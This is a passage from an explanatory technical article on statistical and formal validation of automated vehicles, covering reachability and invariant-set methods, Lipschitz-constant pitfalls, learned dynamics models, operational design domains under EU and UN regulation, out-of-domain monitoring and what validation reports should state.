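A finer grid describes the set more accurately, but its size grows exponentially with the number of state variables, just as a grid of test runs does. Methods that use simple shapes need less computation, but they work only for systems with a suitable structure. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) lists methods for linear systems, neural networks, and systems that switch between modes. A commercial truck's planning software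 is unlikely to fit neatly into any of these categories, and black-box testers can't see its equations anyway.

Lew and colleagues' alternative needs only simulation runs and a Lipschitz constant. They simulate the system from randomly drawn starts, find the smallest convex shape that contains all the end states, and widen it by a margin $\epsilon$. With enough runs, the widened shape contains every reachable end state with high probability.

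They conclude that sampling near the boundary of the set of starts is enough. For the 17.5-metre range, with $L = 1.5$ and a margin of 3 metres, their formula requires 63 uniform draws for 95% confidence, but only six if each draw picks one end of the range at random.

That saving also requires that the outermost starts produce the outermost results. If the result is the square of the start, starts from −1 to 1 give results from 0 to 1, but both ends of the range give 1, so testers who ran only the ends would miss the results near 0. The condition holds for the state of a system that follows a smooth differential equation, because its paths can't cross. It can easily fail for a safety margin, which may be smallest for a start in the middle of the range.

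### Sets that a system never leaves

The results so far apply to runs of a fixed length, but a vehicle may operate for hours. A set of states is *forward invariant* if the system, once inside, always stays inside. To prove this, testers only need to show that one step from any state in the set leads to a state in the set. The same reasoning then applies to every later step, for as long as the system runs.

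The same reasoning can extend a result from short runs to longer ones. Suppose a car passes every crosswalk safely if it approaches within a certain range of speeds and distances, and each run ends with the car approaching the next crosswalk within that same range. The result for one crosswalk then covers a whole trip. A test that stops recording once the car has passed the pedestrian can't support this conclusion, because it doesn't show how the car begins its next approach.

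An invariant set isn't necessarily safe. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, point out that the states from which a collision is inevitable can form an invariant set. Testers have to check both that the system stays in the set and that the set contains no collisions.

#### Almost invariant sets

Weng and colleagues treat the operational design domain as a set that the vehicle shouldn't leave, and they use two kinds of sampling to test whether it stays inside. In the first, they cover the set with cubes and simulate a run from the centre of each. They calculate the number of cubes by dividing the volume of the set by the volume of a cube. One of their car-following examples has two speeds from 0 to 16 m/s and a gap from 5.5 to 60 metres, so cubes two units wide give 1,744 centres. Adding a third vehicle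 with the same ranges would raise this to about 380,000.

The second method draws starts at random and calls the set *ε-almost invariant* if the chance of leaving it in one step is at most $\varepsilon$. The clean-run formula then gives the number of runs needed. When other vehicles behave unpredictably, the paper combines the two methods and runs the system repeatedly from each centre.

The dynamics also let testers concentrate on starts near the set's boundary. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds and neither vehicle exceeds 16 m/s, the gap can't change by more than 1.6 metres in one step. A gap of 40 metres therefore can't fall below the 5.5-metre minimum without first entering the 1.6-metre strip above it. This strip is only 3% of the range of gaps, so an upper bound of 0.001 on the chance of leaving the set in one step from the strip becomes about 0.00003 for starts drawn uniformly from the whole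 set.

They narrow the other vehicle's behaviour in a similar way. The most dangerous thing the vehicle ahead can do is brake as hard as possible, so they simulate that. Drawing its acceleration at random took about five times as many samples to reach the same result.

If the vehicle does leave the set, the next task is to find a smaller one that it stays in. Weng and colleagues' search removes starts that lead outside the set, adds newly reached states, and repeats with smaller cubes. The search took 1,070 seconds of simulation time for an aggressive driving program and 1,720 for a cautious one. The cautious program's safe set contained the aggressive program's.

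Weng and colleagues don't count exceeding the upper limit on a speed or gap as leaving the set. This matters for chaining because the test shows whether the gap becomes too small, but not what happens once the vehicles exceed 16 m/s.

An almost invariant set also doesn't guarantee that runs will stay inside it indefinitely. If the chance of leaving were 0.001 at every 0.1-second step, 45% of runs would have left after a minute. The share could be higher, because the 0.001 limit applies to starts drawn from the sampling distribution. After one step the states have a different distribution, and they may be concentrated in the small part of the set from which the system escapes.

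#### Invariant sets from random data

Strong, Kashani and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data*, remove the remaining probability by adding a known Lipschitz constant. They need only a collection of recorded states, each with the state that followed it one step later. The algorithm begins with the whole allowed region as its candidate set and divides it into cubes. It then does the following:

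1. For each cube, find the nearest recorded state, and let $r$ be the radius around it needed to cover the cube.
2. Draw a region of radius $Lr$ around the state that followed. Every state in the cube must move into this region.
3. Keep the cube if the region lies wholly inside the candidate set, and remove it if the region lies wholly outside.
4. If the region is partly inside, divide the cube into smaller ones, or remove it if it is already at the minimum size.
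5. Repeat until nothing changes.

The remaining cubes form a set that the system never leaves, provided that $L$ is correct and there are no disturbances. Looking only one step ahead helps greatly because the guaranteed limit on how far two states can separate grows by a factor of $L$ with each step. In one example $L$ is 5.728, so the limit would grow by a factor of about 38 million over ten steps.

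If the data are too sparse or $L$ is too large, the result can be an empty set, which is invariant but useless. In the example with $L = 5.728$, the allowed region has an area of 4. The largest invariant set found from 10,000 random samples had an area of 3.286. An earlier method that chose its own samples found a set with an area of 3.467 from only 2,178 samples.

Strong and colleagues also prove how many random samples are enough, if the system contracts towards the inside of some set and the cubes are small enough. For that example, with a minimum cube radius of 0.01, their formula gives about 540,000 samples for 95% confidence. They note that this is a worst case, and their experiments, on two systems with two variables each, needed far fewer. But for a five-variable region of the same width, the formula gives about 9 trillion.

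### When the assumed limit is wrong

Every guarantee above depends on a limit $L$ on how quickly behaviour changes, and testers often have to estimate $L$ from the same runs. The largest rate of change they find by comparing pairs of runs can never exceed the true $L$ and may be far below it.

The invented car from the first section has 20 metres to stop. Suppose its testers sample only speeds from 20 to 30 km/h. At 30 km/h it stops with 11.5 metres to spare, and within the sampled range each extra 1 km/h reduces that margin by at most 0.43 metres, which is the estimate of $L$. Dividing the margin by this estimate suggests that the car is safe for another 26.8 km/h, up to 56.8 km/h. But the car hits the pedestrian from any speed above 51.6 km/h, because stopping distance rises faster at higher speeds and the estimate of $L$ is therefore too low above 30 km/h.

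Engineers who know the reaction time and braking force can correct this error by using equations to calculate $L$ for the higher speeds too. They then have to show that the equations still hold at those speeds, for example that the brakes deliver the same force when stopping from 60 km/h.

Faults and software rules can break the assumption of a finite $L$ even inside the range. At 43.2 km/h the car with the faulty brakes jumps from a 5-metre margin to a collision, so no finite $L$ exists. Someone who tested every whole number of km/h from 20 to 50 would still estimate $L$ at about 0.62 metres per km/h. Using that estimate, the run at 43 km/h would seem to show that every speed within 8 km/h of it is safe, including those in the faulty band.

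Driving software has many switches, such as a threshold at which emergency braking begins. Donzé and Maler show that sensitivity usually jumps when a system changes mode, because for a moment two neighbouring runs follow different equations. They give a formula for the jump, so a tube can continue through it, but the formula assumes that neighbouring runs all cross the threshold. It fails if one run just reaches the threshold and its neighbour just misses it. One car then brakes and the other doesn't, so the runs may end far apart however close together they began.

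Collisions cause the same problem. A robot may stumble if its foot catches the edge of a step, but a foot one millimetre higher would clear it. The starts that lead to a stumble may be a tiny part of the range, but they are often the ones a safety test is meant to find.

Neural controllers are usually continuous, so a Lipschitz constant exists, but it can be very large. Multiplying the limits for a network's layers gives a simple upper limit for the whole network. If each of five layers can triple the difference between two inputs, the product is 243. If the safety margin were equally sensitive, a 3-metre margin would cover starts within 1.2 centimetres. Covering the 17.5-metre range would take 709 runs instead of five, and covering five such variables would take about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ runs. The true constant may be much smaller than this product, but proving a smaller one takes further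 analysis.

### Learned models and unseen behaviour

Testers who don't have the system's equations may try to learn its dynamics by training a neural network on recorded runs, then use the network to simulate runs from new starts. The network produces a prediction even for starts unlike any in its training data, but whether that prediction is meaningful depends on how much information the recorded runs contain about the system's dynamics.

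Many systems can settle into more than one long-term behaviour. A walking robot recovers its balance after a light push, but may fall and stay down after a hard one. Each such behaviour is an *attractor*, and the starts that lead to it are its *basin of attraction*. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without suitable assumptions about the system's structure, general-purpose deep learning usually can't use runs from one basin to learn a model that predicts what happens in another.

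For example, suppose a state $x$ changes at the rate $x - x^3$. From any positive start it settles at 1, and from any negative start it settles at −1. A second system follows the same rule when $x$ is positive, but changes at the rate $x$ when it is negative. The two rules join smoothly at zero. From −0.5, the first system settles at −1, while the second decreases without limit. Runs from positive starts are identical in the two systems, so a network trained only on such runs, however many, cannot distinguish between the systems.

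Göring and colleagues also prove that if a model fails to reproduce one attractor, its error over the whole state space is proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. If the missed basin covers 30% of the starts, a small error on the other 70% doesn't reduce the error from that 30%.

Prediction within a single basin is more promising. Göring and colleagues report that current methods may generalise to starts near the training data if those starts lead to the same long-term behaviour. A tester who relies on this needs evidence that the new starts are in the same basin, which the learned model can't provide if its training data doesn't show where the basin ends.

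Known physics can narrow down what a system might do from an untested start. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to build physical laws into a learned model. In one, a neural network predicts another vehicle's steering and acceleration, and equations of motion turn these into a path. Every predicted path then stays within the vehicle's physical limits, even from an unfamiliar start. But braking and swerving may both be physically possible from that start, and the equations don't determine which one the driver will choose.

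## Matching the validated range to the range of operation

To apply a test result to real operation, testers need to know which initial conditions occur in operation but not in the tests. Comparing the two ranges is awkward because the sampled range is a set of numbers, while manufacturers usually describe the operating range in words, such as "urban roads, light rain".

### Turning a description into numbers

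*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers fully automated vehicles, defines an operational design domain as the conditions under which an automated driving system is specifically designed to function. The manufacturer sets the domain's limits, and the vehicle has to recognise them as it drives. These limits include rain, snow, fog, time of day, light level, lane markings, the type of road and, where relevant, the area.

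Few of these are starting values in a simulation, so testers have to work out what each phrase means for the quantities that the simulator uses:

| Description | What to measure | What it changes in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Urban roads | Speed limits, number of lanes, position of parked cars | The car's starting speed, and how far away a pedestrian comes into view |
| Light rain | Rainfall per hour, depth of water on the road | Braking deceleration, and how far the sensors can see |
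| Daytime | Height of the sun, light level | Glare, and the contrast between a pedestrian and the background |

Suppose a team defines light rain as at most 2.5 mm per hour. Ten minutes after a storm, the rainfall is within that limit, but the road may still be under water and the car may brake worse than in any test. The team therefore needs a limit on water on the road as well as on rainfall.

An operational design domain also doesn't limit how close other road users come. A manufacturer can exclude snow, but not a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van on an urban road. Testers have to get ranges for these variables from other sources, such as traffic records. The EU regulation's advice for critical situations is to cover reasonably foreseeable values, not only recorded ones.

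A manufacturer might describe an aircraft's runway detector as suitable for "daytime approaches in clear air". Moss and colleagues tested a runway detector by varying only the glide slope and the distance to the runway. To check whether a detector fits the manufacturer's description, testers would also need ranges for the height of the sun, the visibility in kilometres and the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

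The EU regulation specifies the required range for some manoeuvres. When another vehicle cuts in, an ordinary automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above $v/12 + 0.25$ seconds, where $v$ is the difference in speed in metres per second, and the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Multiplying by $v$ gives a gap of 4 metres at a difference of 20 km/h and 27 metres at 60 km/h. The required range therefore has a curved edge, so a box can't match it exactly. A box that includes only gaps above 27 metres leaves out required starts at the smaller speed difference. Track tests of this manoeuvre must include both avoidable and unavoidable collisions.

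A car can meet such a rule and still collide from some starting conditions. At any speed up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at up to 5 km/h. But if something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to slow down by at least 20 km/h before impact. In the earlier parked-van example, the car slowed from about 50 to 24 km/h before it hit the pedestrian, which would satisfy this requirement.

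### What the rules require

The EU regulation is binding, and its listed scenarios are a minimum. Manufacturers must add others to cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the operational design domain. They must also document how they generated these scenarios and provide evidence for the values they chose. The parts of the regulation on scenarios and simulation don't set a percentage of the domain to cover or a minimum number of runs.

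A footnote suggests a safety target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, although manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this target, using only driving data, would take about 30 million hours of driving without a death.

Manufacturers who rely on simulation must also show that their simulator is credible. They compare it with real vehicles on measures such as speed, position and the moment of braking, and justify the difference they tolerate. They then estimate the remaining uncertainty and add safety margins to allow for it. The scenarios compared must cover as much of the relevant domain as possible, and the result of the comparison defines the "envelope" in which the simulator can support the assessment.

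The simulator has its own validated range. If a team has compared it with real cars only on dry roads, 10,000 simulated runs on wet roads are weak evidence of how the real car brakes there, even though the sampled range includes wet roads.

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted an international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) formally notified the participating countries on 30 July. They have six months from then to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

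This regulation will require manufacturers to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. UN News (2026) reports that the regulation also sets strict credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones. Manufacturers will therefore have to argue that their tests cover enough, rather than point to a fixed list of tests.

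Other documents are guidance, such as the one Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues (2025) wrote to help readers interpret the EU regulation. The UN equivalent was still a draft in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. ISO 34503 offers a common way to describe operational design domains, and ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault. ISO 26262 is the basis for the EU regulation's method of deciding which simulation tools need a full credibility check.

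### Counting starts outside the sampled range

Once both ranges are expressed in numbers, testers can record starts from real operation and count how many lie outside the sampled range. The clean-run formula works here too, counting starts outside the range instead of failures. If none of 2,995 independent recorded starts lies outside, the share outside is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. If 12 lie outside, the estimated share is 0.4%, with an upper limit of about 0.65% at the same confidence.

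Testers can use this limit as the $\eta$ in the density-ratio bound. But the failure probability inside the range has its own 95% limit, and the chance that at least one of the two limits is wrong could be as high as 10%. To keep that chance to 5%, they can use 97.5% confidence for each limit, which takes 3,688 runs without a failure and 3,688 recorded starts, all inside the range.

The records have to include the variables the study held fixed. For example, if every test took place on a dry road, a wet road is outside the validated range.

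Testers also need a rule for which moment counts as the start of an encounter, because real traffic doesn't reset between encounters. If they record the start when the car is 35 metres from the crosswalk, every starting distance is within the crosswalk study's range, even if a pedestrian later steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead. If they instead record the start when the pedestrian first becomes visible, the distance is 15 metres, which is outside the range.

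Initial conditions sampled on the same day aren't independent, since they share the same weather. Suppose the 2,995 starts come from 30 randomly chosen days, all of them dry. If it rains on 5% of days, there is a 21% chance that all 30 will be dry. The testers have only 30 independent observations of whether it rains, not 2,995, so they can only claim that fewer than 9.5% of days are wet.

#### Records from another city or season

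*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with random cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. Records from one city in summer reflect the probabilities for only that city and season. Even with 100,000 such records, anywhere from zero to 100% of winter initial conditions could fall outside the validated range.

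Suppose a quarter of a year's driving takes place in winter, and the records from the rest of the year limit the share outside the validated range to 0.1%. The limit for the whole year is then $0.75 \times 0.001 + 0.25$, or about 25%. If the testers had drawn their 2,995 records at random from the whole year's driving and found none outside the range, the limit would have been 0.1%.

Some differences affect only how often each input occurs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct response to an input can also change between countries, because traffic rules differ. The EU approval certificate therefore lists the countries and areas for which the manufacturer has declared that the system was assessed against local traffic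 rules.

### Widening the tests

When records show starts outside the sampled range, testers can extend the tests to include them and keep their earlier runs. Suppose 5% of operation lies outside the old range, and the testers draw starts in each part as often as they occur in operation. In the new part, 299 clean runs limit the failure probability to 1%, which adds at most 0.05% to the overall figure. To keep the overall figure below 0.1%, they need a limit of about 0.053% in the old part, which makes up the other 95% of operation. That takes 5,691 clean runs. Each of these limits has 95% confidence on its own.

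Wider tests may also reveal failures. The invented car hits the pedestrian from any speed above 51.6 km/h. More testing won't change that, so the engineers have to improve the car or keep it from driving that fast.

### Restricting operation to the tested range

The manufacturer could cap the hypothetical car's speed at 50 km/h, so that every approach in the town begins at a tested speed. But the cap would change the operating distribution. A quarter of approaches now begin above 50 km/h, and with the cap, most of these would presumably begin at exactly 50.

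Only about 100 of 2,995 uniform draws from 20 to 50 km/h fall in the top 1 km/h. Even if none of those runs fails, the failure probability at those speeds could still be 3%, which would add about 0.7% to the overall figure. The testers should therefore add runs at 50 km/h, even though the range already includes that speed.

Restrictions work best on things the vehicle controls or can look up, such as its speed, its route and the time of day. Weather is harder, because it can change during a trip.

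The EU's rules on automated valet parking combine a narrow operating range with a stricter requirement. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since March 2026, limits these systems to 30 km/h in parking areas. The vehicle must avoid every collision in its direction of travel, including with late cut-ins and hidden pedestrians. Low speed makes this requirement more realistic, because a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in 5.8 metres from 30 km/h and in 23 metres from 60 km/h.

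The valet parking tests also reflect the system's surroundings. Testers take the smallest road user that the system can detect and place it behind a curve, at both ends of a ramp and in a parking space. Because a car park can change after approval, the operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions while driving

A vehicle can also watch for conditions that the tests didn't cover and switch to a safe fallback. The EU regulation requires this at the edge of the operational design domain. The vehicle must anticipate leaving the domain and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary.

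A system can meet unfamiliar inputs inside its domain, so checking the weather, road type and location isn't enough. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A rare European sign is inside the detector's domain, unlike a Chinese sign, but the detector may not have learned it from the few training images that showed it. Poor training settings can also leave the detector unable to recognise a particular sign. Vehicle faults, such as a blurred camera or a software module that treats Fahrenheit readings as Celsius, can have a similar effect.

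Suppose a share $\eta$ of operation lies outside the tested range, the monitor misses a share $u$ of those starts, and the fallback fails with probability $b$. If every missed start could lead to a failure, the starts outside the range add at most

$$\eta\,\bigl(u + (1-u)\,b\bigr)$$

to the failure probability. With $\eta = 2\%$, $u = 10\%$ and $b = 1\%$, this is 0.22% instead of 2%.

The number $u$ is the hardest of these to establish. If the monitor detects 29 unfamiliar starts in a row, $u$ is below 10% at 95% confidence, but only if the 29 are a random sample of the unfamiliar starts that occur in operation. Testers can try only the kinds of start they have thought of, and a monitor that detects fog may miss a blurred lens.

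A more sensitive monitor misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. If the monitor in this example also stops the car on 1% of familiar starts, about a third of its alarms are false. Each unnecessary stop carries a risk, for example from the traffic behind. A monitor can also reject correct information, as the altitude filter on ispace's lunar lander did.

Even a correct warning may come too late. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle should normally aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during its safe stop. From 50 km/h, this takes 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. If the monitor takes a second to recognise fog, the car travels 38 metres in untested conditions before it stops. A warning doesn't help when a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, because the emergency has already begun.

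Unfamiliar combinations of familiar values are harder still to detect. The records may include cars at 30 m/s and gaps of 20 metres, but never both together. A monitor that checks each variable separately would miss this combination. Checking combinations takes far more data. Five variables divided into ten intervals each give 100,000 combinations, and 2,995 records can cover at most 3% of them. If starts were spread evenly across the combinations, a monitor that stopped the car for every new one would do so at least 97% of the time.

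#### Checking a new environment before deployment

Some of this checking can take place before the vehicle goes anywhere new. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, describe a method for systems that use a camera to estimate their position:

1. Record runs in the original environment and model how often the camera software makes each kind of error. The data are limited, so the model gives each error rate as an interval.
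2. Calculate the lowest probability of safety, $1-\beta$, that any error rates within those intervals could produce.
3. Record runs in the new environment and calculate the probability, $1-\gamma$, that its error rates lie within the intervals.

The result is a safety probability together with the confidence that it applies in the new environment. For example, suppose the model has a single error rate, which can range from 2% to 6%. In the new environment, the software makes errors on 20 of 500 independent images. If every error rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate lies within this range is about 97%. With 40 errors, it is 3%. With two errors in 50 images, it is about 52%, because 50 images are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

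Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they lower the guaranteed safety because step 2 then has to allow for worse error rates.

One of Peper and colleagues' tests used a simulated car that has to gain momentum between two hills to reach the top of one. They report that the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones. The method needs recordings from the new environment, so it can't be applied to one nobody has visited. It also assumes that engineers know the controller and the car's dynamics, so a change such as worn brakes could invalidate the result.

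### What a validation report should state

A reader who knows only that 2,995 runs were clean can't compare the tests with the operating range. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to describe how they selected scenarios, which tools they used, and the results, with their uncertainty and interpretation. For the invented car, a short summary could look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Variable varied | Starting speed, 20 to 50 km/h |
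| Source of the range | The testers' judgement, without traffic data |
| Variables held fixed | One pedestrian, who steps out 20 metres ahead; dry road |
| Disturbances | None; no glare |
| Sampling distribution | Uniform |
| Failure rule | The car touches the pedestrian |
| Runs | 2,995 independent runs of one software version, with no failures |
| Result | Failure probability below 0.001 for these draws, at 95% confidence |
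| Simulator | Compared with track tests from 20 to 50 km/h on a dry road |
| Operation outside the range | A quarter of approaches in the town begin above 50 km/h; no data on wet roads |
| Wider claim | Also safe below 20 km/h; no claim above 50 km/h or on wet roads |

Without the row on fixed variables, a reader might assume the result covers pedestrians at any distance. The report should also record the simulator version and the random seeds, so that others can repeat a run exactly. If the engineers changed the software during testing, the report should show which version each run used.

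The report should also give the argument for any claim that goes beyond the validated range. Here, the testers claim that the car is safe below 20 km/h because a slower car needs less distance to stop. That argument assumes the car detects the pedestrian just as quickly and brakes just as hard at 10 km/h as at 20. This would be false if the automatic braking system switched off at very low speeds, so the report should cite the design document or test that rules this out.
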